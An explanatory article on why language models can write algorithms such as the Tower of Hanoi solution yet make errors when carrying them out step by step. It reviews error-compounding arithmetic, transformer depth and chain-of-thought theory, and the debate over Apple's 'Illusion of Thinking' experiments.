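# Why language models can write an algorithm yet fail to carry it out step by step

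## The difference between writing a method and carrying it out

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text, including code. These models are good at writing algorithms, which are exact step-by-step methods that solve every instance of a problem. They are much less reliable at carrying out the same algorithms themselves, in writing, for hundreds or thousands of steps.

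The usual example is Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and found very high accuracy in a small number of trials. But when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the moves themselves in *The Illusion of Thinking*, its lists for 10 disks often went wrong around move 100. People would do badly at this too. A writer in O'Reilly's *Hanoi Turned Upside Down* knows the algorithm but still expects to get lost somewhere in the 32,767 moves that 15 disks require. People get tired and bored, though, which can't explain a model's errors.

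Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, had six models write Python programs for 1,113 problems in arithmetic, sorting, graph search and similar areas. The models reached the right answer 17.4% of the time when they worked through their own programs in text, and 48.8% of the time when Python ran the same programs. Because the programs were identical, differences in the code can't explain the gap. The six were mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

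### How a model produces text

A model handles text in pieces called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token is roughly four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again on the new text. Nothing in this loop checks whether a token is right, so a wrong step stays in the text the model uses to compute everything after it.

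The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens for models such as Claude Fable 5.2, which can write up to 128,000 tokens per request. It also warns that accuracy declines as the window fills.

A model can use some of that space for a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it writes before its answer and can read back. This matters a great deal for long procedures, because the model has to keep intermediate results somewhere. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that even very large models could not dependably look up and add more than about six numbers if they had to answer immediately. A reasoning model is one trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards),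 to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

Tool use means letting a model call outside software and read the result. The tool is often an interpreter, a program that runs code. The model writes Python, the interpreter runs it, and the output enters the context window as text. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model then only has to break the problem into steps that a computer can run.

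Tools can also carry out individual steps while the model manages the sequence. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), the model gpt-oss-120b completed all 64 rounds of MD5, a standard calculation that turns data into a short fingerprint. Each round depends on the one before. Tools did the arithmetic, and the model made the calls in order and passed four exact numbers from each round to the next. So models can carry exact values through a long procedure, at least when tools do the arithmetic.

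### Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and n disks of different sizes. The disks start on peg A, stacked in order of size with the largest at the bottom, and the goal is to move them all to peg C. A player may move only one disk at a time, taking it from the top of a peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, first move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way onto the spare peg, then move the largest to the goal, then move the smaller ones on top of it. Moving the smaller ones is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so a program can solve it by calling itself, a technique that programmers call recursion. Cafiero, in *Towers of Hanoi*, a university teaching page, gives a solution in Python. A slightly shorter version looks like this:

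```python
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
    print("disk", n, start, "to", goal)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

For three disks, the call is `hanoi(3, "A", "C", "B")`, and the program prints seven moves. The table also shows the position after each move, which the program does not print. Each peg's disks are listed from bottom to top, and disk 1 is the smallest.

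| Move | Disk | From, to | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1 | A to C | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | A to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | C to B | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3 | A to C | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | B to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | B to C | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | A to C | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

Let T(n) be the number of moves the program needs for n disks. It moves n − 1 disks twice and the largest disk once, so T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(0) = 0. Adding 1 to both sides gives T(n) + 1 = 2(T(n − 1) + 1). So T(n) + 1 starts at 1 and doubles with every extra disk, which makes T(n) = 2^n − 1.

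No method can solve the puzzle in fewer moves. The proof in *PRIME* (2026) starts with the largest disk, which has to move at some point. When it does, nothing can be on top of it and the peg it moves to must be empty, so the other n − 1 disks are all on the third peg. Getting them there takes at least the minimum number of moves for n − 1 disks. After the largest disk moves to the goal peg for the last time, the others have to move on top of it, which takes at least that many moves again. The minimum for n disks is therefore at least twice the minimum for n − 1, plus one, and the program uses exactly that many moves.

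The program stays the same for any number of disks, apart from the number in the call, but the list of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens to write.

| Disks | Lines in the program | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 70 |
| 8 | 6 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 6 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 15 | 6 | 32,767 | about 330,000 |
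| 20 | 6 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million |

At 20 disks the list is too long for any of the context windows above, and a model that can write 128,000 tokens per request runs out of room at 14 disks. The lists for eight or ten disks fit easily, so the hard limit on length can't explain mistakes in them.

*BeyondBench* (2025) shows one such failure by Qwen3-4B, a small non-reasoning model, on the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, whose shortest solution takes 127 moves. The model's first 22 moves are right. Its move 23 takes disk 5 from peg A to peg C, but in the shortest solution disk 5 has already left peg A at move 16. About 40 more invalid moves follow, and at move 63 the output has all the disks on peg C. The rules make this impossible, because clearing the six smaller disks off the largest one takes at least 63 moves, so the largest disk cannot move before move 64.

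### A running value in arithmetic

Long arithmetic poses the same kind of problem with numbers in place of disks. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, use procedures in which every line combines two earlier values. Here is their illustrative example with 6 and 2 as the starting values S1 and S2:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 8 |
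| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 6 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 ÷ S2 | 3 |
| 4 | S6 = S5 × S3 | 24 |
| 5 | S7 = S6 − S4 | 18 |

A child could do any one of these steps, but step 5 needs the result of step 2, so that value has to be kept track of during steps 3 and 4. If step 2 gives 5 instead of 6, S5 becomes 2.5, S6 becomes 20, and the final answer comes out as 15, even though the arithmetic in every later step is correct. Panda and colleagues gave 15 models procedures like this one, written out in full. On average, 63% of the models' first answers were right for procedures with 5 steps, and 20% for those with 95.

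### Terms for describing the gap

Sinha and colleagues separate planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying out those steps. Both rely on knowledge, by which they mean information about the types of step and how to combine them. In the arithmetic example, the written procedure is the plan, and knowing how to divide is part of the knowledge.

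The distinction between writing a method and carrying it out is a little less clear for Tower of Hanoi. Someone who has the full list of moves only needs to update the pegs, but someone who has the recursive program also needs to work out which move it produces next. That can feel like planning, but it counts as execution here because the program already determines every move.

The state is the information that must carry over from one step to the next, such as which disk is on which peg, or the values of S3 and S4. A trace is the written record of every step and state in one execution, like the table of seven moves. A bare list of moves leaves out which disks are on which pegs, so a model that continues the list has to reconstruct the position from everything it has written so far. Continuing is easier for a computer running the program, because its memory holds the unfinished calls exactly.

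Step accuracy is the probability that a single step is correct. Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if the model updates its previous state correctly, even if that state was already wrong. After the error at step 2 above, S5 = 2.5 would count as a correct step. Task accuracy, a stricter measure, is the probability that every step up to a given point is correct, so the same run fails on this measure from step 2 onwards.

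Horizon length is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level, usually 50%. If 51 of 100 runs have no errors through step 80 and only 49 have none through step 81, the horizon length is 81. A model with step accuracy close to 100% can still have a fairly short horizon, because in a task of a thousand steps it has a thousand chances to make an error.

### Recalling, devising and executing

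When a model produces a correct program for Tower of Hanoi, it may be recalling one. Solutions probably appear in hundreds of code repositories, forum answers and tutorials, according to the O'Reilly article, and the puzzle is a standard exercise for students. When the blogger Goedecke gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the 10-disk puzzle, the model's chain of thought began with the classic recursive solution and the correct count of 1,023 moves, followed by the claim that generating them all manually was impossible. Lawsen takes correct programs as a sign that the models' reasoning is intact. That seems too generous for a puzzle this famous, because the programs show that the models know the method but not whether they could have found it.

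Devising a method for an unfamiliar problem is harder, and models do fail at it. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, Python ran the programs faithfully but got fewer than half the answers right, so most of the remaining failures must have come from the programs themselves. In the tests in *AlgoPilot* (2026), code generation succeeded in 83 to 92% of runs, and some failures came from algorithms that were too slow for the size of the problem. Shojaee and colleagues found that models managed long stretches of Tower of Hanoi but failed within a few moves of a river-crossing puzzle, and they tentatively suggest that the difference may be due to how common each puzzle is online.

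Researchers can test execution alone by giving the model the method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) did this for Tower of Hanoi with a rule that picks the disk from the number of the move. The disk's number is the position, counted from the right, of the rightmost 1 in the move number written in binary. Move 12 is 1100, so it takes disk 3. The models didn't have to recall or devise a method, but they still made mistakes as the list of moves grew. The paper attributes these mistakes to small random errors that accumulate, because the fall in accuracy fits a mathematical model of such errors.

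The gap can appear even in short tasks. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 said 9.11 is larger than 9.9, although it could correctly explain how to compare decimals. Zhang argues that the design and training of these models separate explaining a method from carrying it out, and that larger models of the same kind will have the same problem. That is a lot to conclude from such cases. Claude Sonnet 4 got the same comparison right when it came up as a worked example in its own explanation, which looks more like an unreliable ability than a missing one.

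## What theory predicts about long procedures

Theory gives two reasons to expect trouble with long procedures. Small errors add up, and transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before they have to produce output.

### How errors add up

If a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, its task accuracy after t steps, meaning the probability that it has made no errors, is p^t. The horizon length is the value of t at which this accuracy equals the chosen level of success, s. Taking logarithms of p^t = s gives t = ln(s)/ln(p).

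| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 10 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | about 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer. As the last column shows, a model that completes 693 steps half the time can complete only about 10 if it has to succeed 99 times out of 100.

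Sinha and colleagues use the formula to show that slow progress on single steps can hide fast progress on long tasks. For the 50% horizon to keep doubling, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The gains shrink each time, so progress would seem to be nearing its end on a test of short questions.

In Tower of Hanoi the number of steps roughly doubles with each disk, which makes the effect more dramatic. Here is what happens to a model that gets 99.7% of moves right:

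| Disks | Moves | Chance of a list with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 91% |
| 6 | 63 | 83% |
| 7 | 127 | 68% |
| 8 | 255 | 46% |
| 9 | 511 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0.2% |

The error rate per move is the same in every row. The solution for one more disk contains the previous solution twice, plus one move, so the new chance of success is the old one squared, times 0.997, the chance of getting that move right. Squaring reduces 91% only to 83%, but it reduces 22% to 5%, and 5% to almost nothing. Plotting success against the number of disks therefore makes the model seem to lose the skill after seven or eight disks, while plotting the same results against the number of moves gives a smooth curve.

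A collapse at a certain number of disks is therefore weak evidence that anything in the model changes at that size, though it doesn't rule out such a change. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, report that in some settings a single extra step made an agent's picture of its task collapse. A constant error rate can't produce that, because one more step then lowers the chance of success by at most 1 − p. But *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) fits a geometric decay, the same kind of curve as p^t, to long reasoning tasks and sums up each model with one number per type of task. Whether performance declines steadily or collapses suddenly may depend on the task.

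The formula also gives the error rate a model must reach as the puzzle grows. To have a 50% chance of solving the puzzle with 10 disks, a model can average at most about one error in 1,500 moves. The limit falls to about one in 47,000 with 15 disks and one in 1.5 million with 20.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant, and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues take these assumptions from Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher who was then at Meta, and use them only as an illustration. However, according to *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a talk with slides from July 2023, LeCun concluded from them that models that write one token at a time cannot be made factual. He argued that if each token is wrong with probability e, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1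 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025.

Critics usually attack the assumption that errors are independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether the training data might pull a model back towards the truth.

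But the argument doesn't require errors to be independent. Let eₖ be the chance of an error at step k if all earlier steps were right. The chance of no error through step t is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − e_t), however the errors depend on each other. If these error rates stay above some fixed positive level, the product shrinks at least exponentially. To avoid this, a model would have to become more and more accurate as it went along. Sinha and colleagues found instead that models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, even when given a history with no errors in it.

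A better reply to LeCun's argument is that models can correct their mistakes. His e is the chance that a token makes a correct answer impossible, so it excludes mistakes that the model later notices and fixes. Suppose a model goes wrong at 0.3% of steps, and at each later step has a 3% chance of repairing the damage. Its chance of being in a correct state levels off at 91% as the task gets longer. Without repairs, that chance would fall to 5% after 1,023 steps. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and treats it as a question for experiments whether systems that check their work behave as if errors were permanent.

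Whether a single error ruins a long procedure depends on what counts as success. In a chain of thought, only the final answer matters, so a model can go back and redo a calculation. In a final list of Tower of Hanoi moves, one illegal move makes the whole list wrong, and the model can't correct it later. LeCun's argument is weak as a claim about language models in general, but its formula fits long lists of moves fairly well.

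### How much a transformer can do per token

A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which each layer updates. A mechanism called attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others, and a small network then processes the result. Each layer needs the output of the one below, so the layers work in sequence. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has 80 layers. It can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but when it produces a token, the 80 layers limit how many calculations it can do in a chain where each depends on the last. This limit stays the same however many steps the question needs.

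Given five cups and a written list of 1,000 shuffles, each of which rearranges all five, a person can find where each cup ends up by following the shuffles one by one. A faster method is to combine the shuffles in pairs, which leaves 500, then combine those in pairs, and so on until one remains. That takes ten rounds. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, but the number of layers in a given model is fixed.

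Complexity theorists sort problems by how deep a circuit has to be to solve them, where depth is the longest chain of logic gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, as long as the number of gates doesn't grow too fast. The cup problem is among the hardest problems in NC¹, where the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ contains problems that TC⁰ does not, which is a standard conjecture, then the cup problem is one of them.

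William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in earlier work that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. If the standard conjecture is true, no such transformer of fixed depth can solve the cup problem for lists of every length, or determine whether a path connects two points in networks of every size. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve the path problem if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

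These results are about inputs that grow without limit. Ten rounds of pairing can handle 1,000 shuffles, and an 80-layer model may well have enough layers for ten rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why such a model would fail at 1,000 shuffles, or at 20.

### What chain of thought adds

Each token a model writes goes back in as input and passes through all the layers. A thousand tokens of working therefore give the model a thousand passes in sequence, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones, but only if the tokens contain those results. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this requirement to explain an earlier experiment, in which models that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than models that answered immediately.

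In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) work out how much a model gains from a chain of thought of a given length. Their main theorem concerns Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape. If a Turing machine solves a problem in t steps, and t grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, some transformer can solve it with t tokens of working, plus the tokens needed to write the result.

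| Length of the chain | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Grows with log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with a very small (logarithmic) memory |
| Grows in proportion to n | Any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cup problem |
| Grows as any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

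In the proof, each token records only what changed in that step: the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer finds what is at a given place on the tape by attending to the last token that recorded a write there. A bare list of Tower of Hanoi moves also records only changes, and a model can find where disk 3 is by looking for disk 3's last move. So leaving the disks' positions out of the list makes the task harder but not impossible.

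The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the transformer become more precise as the text gets longer, though this increase can be slow. It also assumes that attention puts equal weight on the tokens it selects and none on the rest. Each position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself, and normalisation, a standard operation inside the layers, must take a slightly more general form than in real models.

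Li and colleagues prove a similar result with numbers of fixed precision. Their transformer simulates a circuit by writing one token for each logic gate, so a circuit with T gates takes T tokens. The embedding size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. However, the theorem allows a different transformer for every input length, with the circuit's wiring built into the numbers that mark each position, whereas a solver uses one method for inputs of every size.

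They also trained small transformers from scratch. On the cup problem, models without a chain of thought were right about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five options, while models with one solved it well. They got a similar result on a long arithmetic task, which was to square a number repeatedly and keep only the remainder after division by a prime. Models had great difficulty learning this without a chain of thought, but with one, a single layer was enough. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), transformers trained to find paths in networks of 5 to 35 points performed at chance on all but the smallest networks when they answered immediately. With a long enough chain, they were always right at every size.

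### Why "can represent" does not mean "executes reliably"

A negative theorem shows that no transformer of a certain kind can solve a problem, so no amount of training will help. A positive theorem shows only that suitable weights (the numbers that training adjusts) exist. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their positive results do not imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively.

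Even a model that learned the right method would carry it out imperfectly. In the proofs, attention picks out exactly the right token every time. In a real model, it nearly always gives some weight to other tokens, and a longer input has more tokens that can draw weight away from the right one. A method that is exact in theory therefore has a small error rate at each step, and the chance of completing t steps correctly is again p^t.

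The theorems also explain less about the two running examples than one might expect. Adding up a list of numbers is not inherently serial, because circuits of fixed depth can do it. The TC⁰ limit therefore doesn't rule out the task, and when even very large models get short sums wrong without a chain of thought, as the previous section mentioned, the failure must come from what they learned or how precisely they compute. Tower of Hanoi has a shortcut too, in the binary rule described earlier, and a model that writes out every move gets at least one full pass through its layers for each of them. So the serial limit, which explains why a model can't skip the working in a task like repeated squaring, doesn't explain why a model goes wrong at move 100 of a list it is writing out in full.

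The theorem about Turing machines covers methods whose running time grows as a fixed power of the input length. In Tower of Hanoi, the number of moves doubles with every disk and eventually outgrows any fixed power, so the theorem gives no guarantee for ever larger stacks. This limitation hardly matters at the sizes people test.

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* included a condition that forced models to write out the state in detail as they went, and this did not raise the number of steps they could manage. A model needs written state to do serial work, but having it evidently isn't enough.

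### Simple methods and general search

How much a model has to keep track of also depends on the method it uses. Each disk in Tower of Hanoi can be on any of three pegs, so n disks have 3^n possible positions, which is 59,049 for 10 disks and more than 14 million for 15. A solution is a path through these positions. A general search method has to keep a record of the positions it has explored, while the special method for Tower of Hanoi follows a short rule and skips almost all of them.

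*Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, proves that small transformers can express certain simple methods of this kind more easily than general search methods. It also reports that models did substantially better when given the simple method as a hint, and that their accuracy then collapsed only on larger puzzles. The proof is about what a small model can represent, so it has the same limits as the theorems above. But the results suggest that some of the collapse in puzzle tests comes from models using a harder method than they need.

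### The Deterministic Horizon

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that the design of transformers limits exact step-by-step work even when the model writes everything down. They find that accuracy drops to 50% after 19 to 31 steps.

In their main test, Guo and colleagues gave 12 models 5,000 problems each. In each problem, the model got a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and a target order. It had to reach that order by swapping neighbouring items, and write out the whole list after every swap. A program checked whether the swaps led to the target. The difficulty of a problem was the smallest number of swaps that solved it. Success fell to 50% at 19 swaps for Qwen-2.5-7B, 22 for GPT-4o, 27 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 31 for o3-mini. Of the problems that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% by themselves and 76–94% when they could call a solver.

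The theory behind the paper replaces the constant error rate with one that rises. At step d, the error rate is ε₀ + g × d, where ε₀ is the rate at the start and g is the increase per step. The chance of getting through m steps without an error is then at most

exp(−ε₀m − g × m(m + 1)/2).

The best fit for GPT-4o has an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The predicted success rate after 22 steps is exp(−(0.44 + 0.253)) = exp(−0.693), or 50%. If the error rate stayed at 2%, success would fall to 50% after about 34 steps. With the rising error rate, success falls to 95% after only two or three steps.

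A rising error rate fits GPT-4o's results much better than a constant one. Models also got 8.9% of steps wrong after a wrong step, compared with 3.1% after a right one. These results contradict two of the assumptions behind p^t, that steps are independent and that the error rate is constant. However, problems with more swaps also tended to have longer lists, so some of the apparent rise may come from list length rather than the number of steps. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and point to similar horizons in other tasks where the size of the state was fixed.

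The paper attributes the rise in error rate to attention spreading over more text as the model writes, blurring the current state. In five open models, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But both change as a run gets longer, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The paper estimates that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in GPT-4o's error rate, and the rest would have to come from an effect that nobody measured. The models are not short of capacity either. The paper calculates that a single attention layer of a large model could read up to about 18,000 bits of information, while the order of 16 items takes 44 bits.

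The evidence that the ceiling is architectural comes mostly from a training experiment. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions with every intermediate list written out. Its accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points on problems of up to 10 swaps, but by only 0.9 points on those with more than 20. They take this as a sign that training can't raise the ceiling, though they acknowledge that they used one small model and a small training set. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest otherwise. In those, small transformers learned to combine shuffles of five items well when they trained on many examples with a chain of thought.

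The comparison with tools also mixes planning with execution. The solver returned the complete list of swaps, so the model only had to call it and copy the answer. Without the solver, the model had to choose the swaps as well as apply them. Choosing them isn't very hard, since bubble sort, which every programming student learns, always finds a shortest solution, but the prompt didn't mention it. When Guo and colleagues classified almost 3,000 failed attempts across all their tasks, 21% had stopped too early and 11% were going round in circles. These look more like failures to decide what to do next than failures to update a list. The researchers describe the gap between 17–42% without the solver and 76–94% with it as an upper limit on what tools can add.

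Other experiments have found much longer runs. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and had them keep a running total, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps. DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100 steps on that task, compared with 29 swaps in the swap experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often listed about 100 correct Tower of Hanoi moves before making an error.

The paper's own results make it hard to argue that these tasks are easier because they have less to keep track of. A running total is a single number, and the position of 10 disks takes only 16 bits to record, compared with 44 for the order of 16 items. But when Guo and colleagues tested models on simulating a simple machine with at most 16 states, whose state takes no more than 4 bits to record, GPT-4o's horizon was 21 steps, about the same as for the swaps. They also define their subject as any task in which a model must keep track of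 one exact state and a single mistake counts as failure, which includes keeping a running total.

The longer runs therefore refute the idea that transformers in general are limited to around 30 steps. That figure describes 12 particular models on particular tasks, and Guo and colleagues do say their horizons indicate a range and are not exact constants. The more modest claim that the error rate rises during a run could still be true, because any steady rise, however small, gives a model a finite horizon. But the rise would sometimes have to be tiny. For GPT-5 to get through 2,100 steps even half the time, its error rate could grow by no more than about 0.00003 percentage points per step, roughly 1/3,000 of the rate fitted to GPT-4o. If the rise comes from the basic design of attention, it is hard to see why it should vary so much between models and tasks.

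## Tower of Hanoi tests and the dispute over them

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025 and revised it in November. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which they took as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning. Critics answered that the tests were unfair, and several groups ran modified versions to check. The models tested all date from early 2025 or before, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to current models.

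### The Apple experiments

The researchers distrusted the usual maths tests because models may have seen the questions in training. On AIME, an American school competition, models did worse on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, although people did better on the 2025 ones. The researchers used four puzzles instead. They could make the puzzles harder without changing the rules, and a program could check every move.

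| Puzzle | Task | Length of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2^n − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for 3 pairs |
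| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one top block at a time | Roughly in proportion to the number of blocks |

The main tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network. Some tests added OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models had no tools and had to write out the whole list of moves. Any valid solution counted, even if it was longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

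On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed almost every time on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was close to perfect with 5 disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8.

The models wrote longer chains of thought as a puzzle grew, until it neared the size where their accuracy collapsed. Beyond that point they wrote shorter ones, even though they were mostly far below their token limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues see the drop as a limit on how far extra reasoning can help. It could also mean that the models had learned to cut long answers short, and later experiments support that explanation for some models.

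The researchers also checked the solutions that Claude drafted in its chain of thought. With up to 4 disks, Claude often found a right answer early and then explored wrong ones. With 5 to 7 disks, later drafts were slightly better than earlier ones. With 8 or more disks, hardly any drafts were right.

### Is the collapse more than accumulated errors?

Because each added disk doubles the number of moves, a constant error rate per move looks like a collapse. This may fully explain why the study reports that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 9 disks. R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with 8 disks, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate, it would succeed about 3% of the time with 9 disks, and 25 attempts would quite often include no success.

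A constant error rate per move doesn't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results so well. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of language models, gives its accuracy as less than 80% with 7 disks and almost zero with 8. If its accuracy with 7 disks was close to 80%, a constant error rate would predict about 64% with 8.

*A model of errors in transformers* offers a mechanism that produces a steeper fall without any change in how a model reasons. The model writes a wrong token once small errors in attention have built up past a threshold. The resulting formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors can go. With q = 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

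1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

Under this formula, a model with 95% accuracy at one length has 53% accuracy at twice that length and 17% at four times that length. A constant error rate would give 90% and 81%. The researchers tested the formula on two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted most of the results well. They present it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. But even this formula would lower Claude's accuracy only from 80% to 33% between 7 and 8 disks, so something else probably changed.

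Shojaee and colleagues argue against blaming random slips because R1 still collapsed at 8 disks when they reran it at temperature zero, a setting that makes the software always pick the most probable token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the setting removes only the randomness in picking tokens. If the model gives a wrong move the highest probability, the software will still pick it. The output is also nearly the same every time, so the test amounts to about one attempt per puzzle size.

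### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues also tested the models with the solution method in the prompt. For Tower of Hanoi, they supplied the standard recursive algorithm in pseudocode and a reminder to track the top disk on each peg. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. They found this surprising because working out a method should take far more computation than following one. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's two lead authors, told Marcus that the model only had to follow the steps.

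This result is less surprising for Tower of Hanoi because the models almost certainly knew the algorithm already. DeepSeek-R1 had recited it without help when Goedecke gave it the 10-disk puzzle, so including it in the prompt added no new information. The test still shows that the models weren't failing for lack of a method, which makes it the study's best evidence that execution was the problem.

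Critics raised the point about familiarity, and the Apple researchers answered it with Checker Jumping, a less famous puzzle. Supplying an algorithm didn't help there either. But the algorithm was a backtracking search, which tries each possible move in turn and goes back when it reaches a dead end. Anyone who follows it by hand has to work through the dead ends too, which can easily take many more steps than the solution contains. The models still had to find a plan, so this test doesn't isolate execution.

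*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models a much better method for the same puzzle. The prompt lists the patterns that lead to dead ends, and any legal move that avoids them is correct, so the model never has to backtrack. The model also had to write out the position after every move, which made it possible to distinguish two kinds of execution error, choosing the wrong move and recording the new position incorrectly. In Checker Jumping, OpenAI's o4-mini mostly chose the right move but recorded the new board incorrectly, typically by leaving out one checker from a long row of identical ones. In Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, it updated the pegs well, and its errors were mostly in choosing the move.

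### Ten disks and twelve disks

The strangest result in the Apple study is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error earlier when the puzzle had more disks. It got through more than 100 moves before its first error with 10 disks, but failed before move 50 with 12.

A longer puzzle gives a model more chances to fail, but it shouldn't make the model fail sooner. The 10-disk and 12-disk puzzles also begin with the same moves. To move 12 disks from peg A to peg C, the recursive program first moves 11 disks from A to B, and to do that, it first moves 10 disks from A to C. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are therefore the complete 10-disk solution, with the two largest disks staying at the bottom of peg A.

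By the same reasoning, the 8-disk solution is the first 255 moves of the 10- and 12-disk solutions. Claude was producing the same opening moves each time, but its first error typically came around move 40 or 50 with 8 disks (the study gives both figures), after move 100 with 10, and before move 50 with 12.

Some of this could be chance. If a model had a constant error rate of 1% per move, 39% of its runs would fail before move 50 and 37% would get past move 100, so comparing two single runs would show very little. Averages over 25 runs would be much steadier and would rarely differ by a factor of two.

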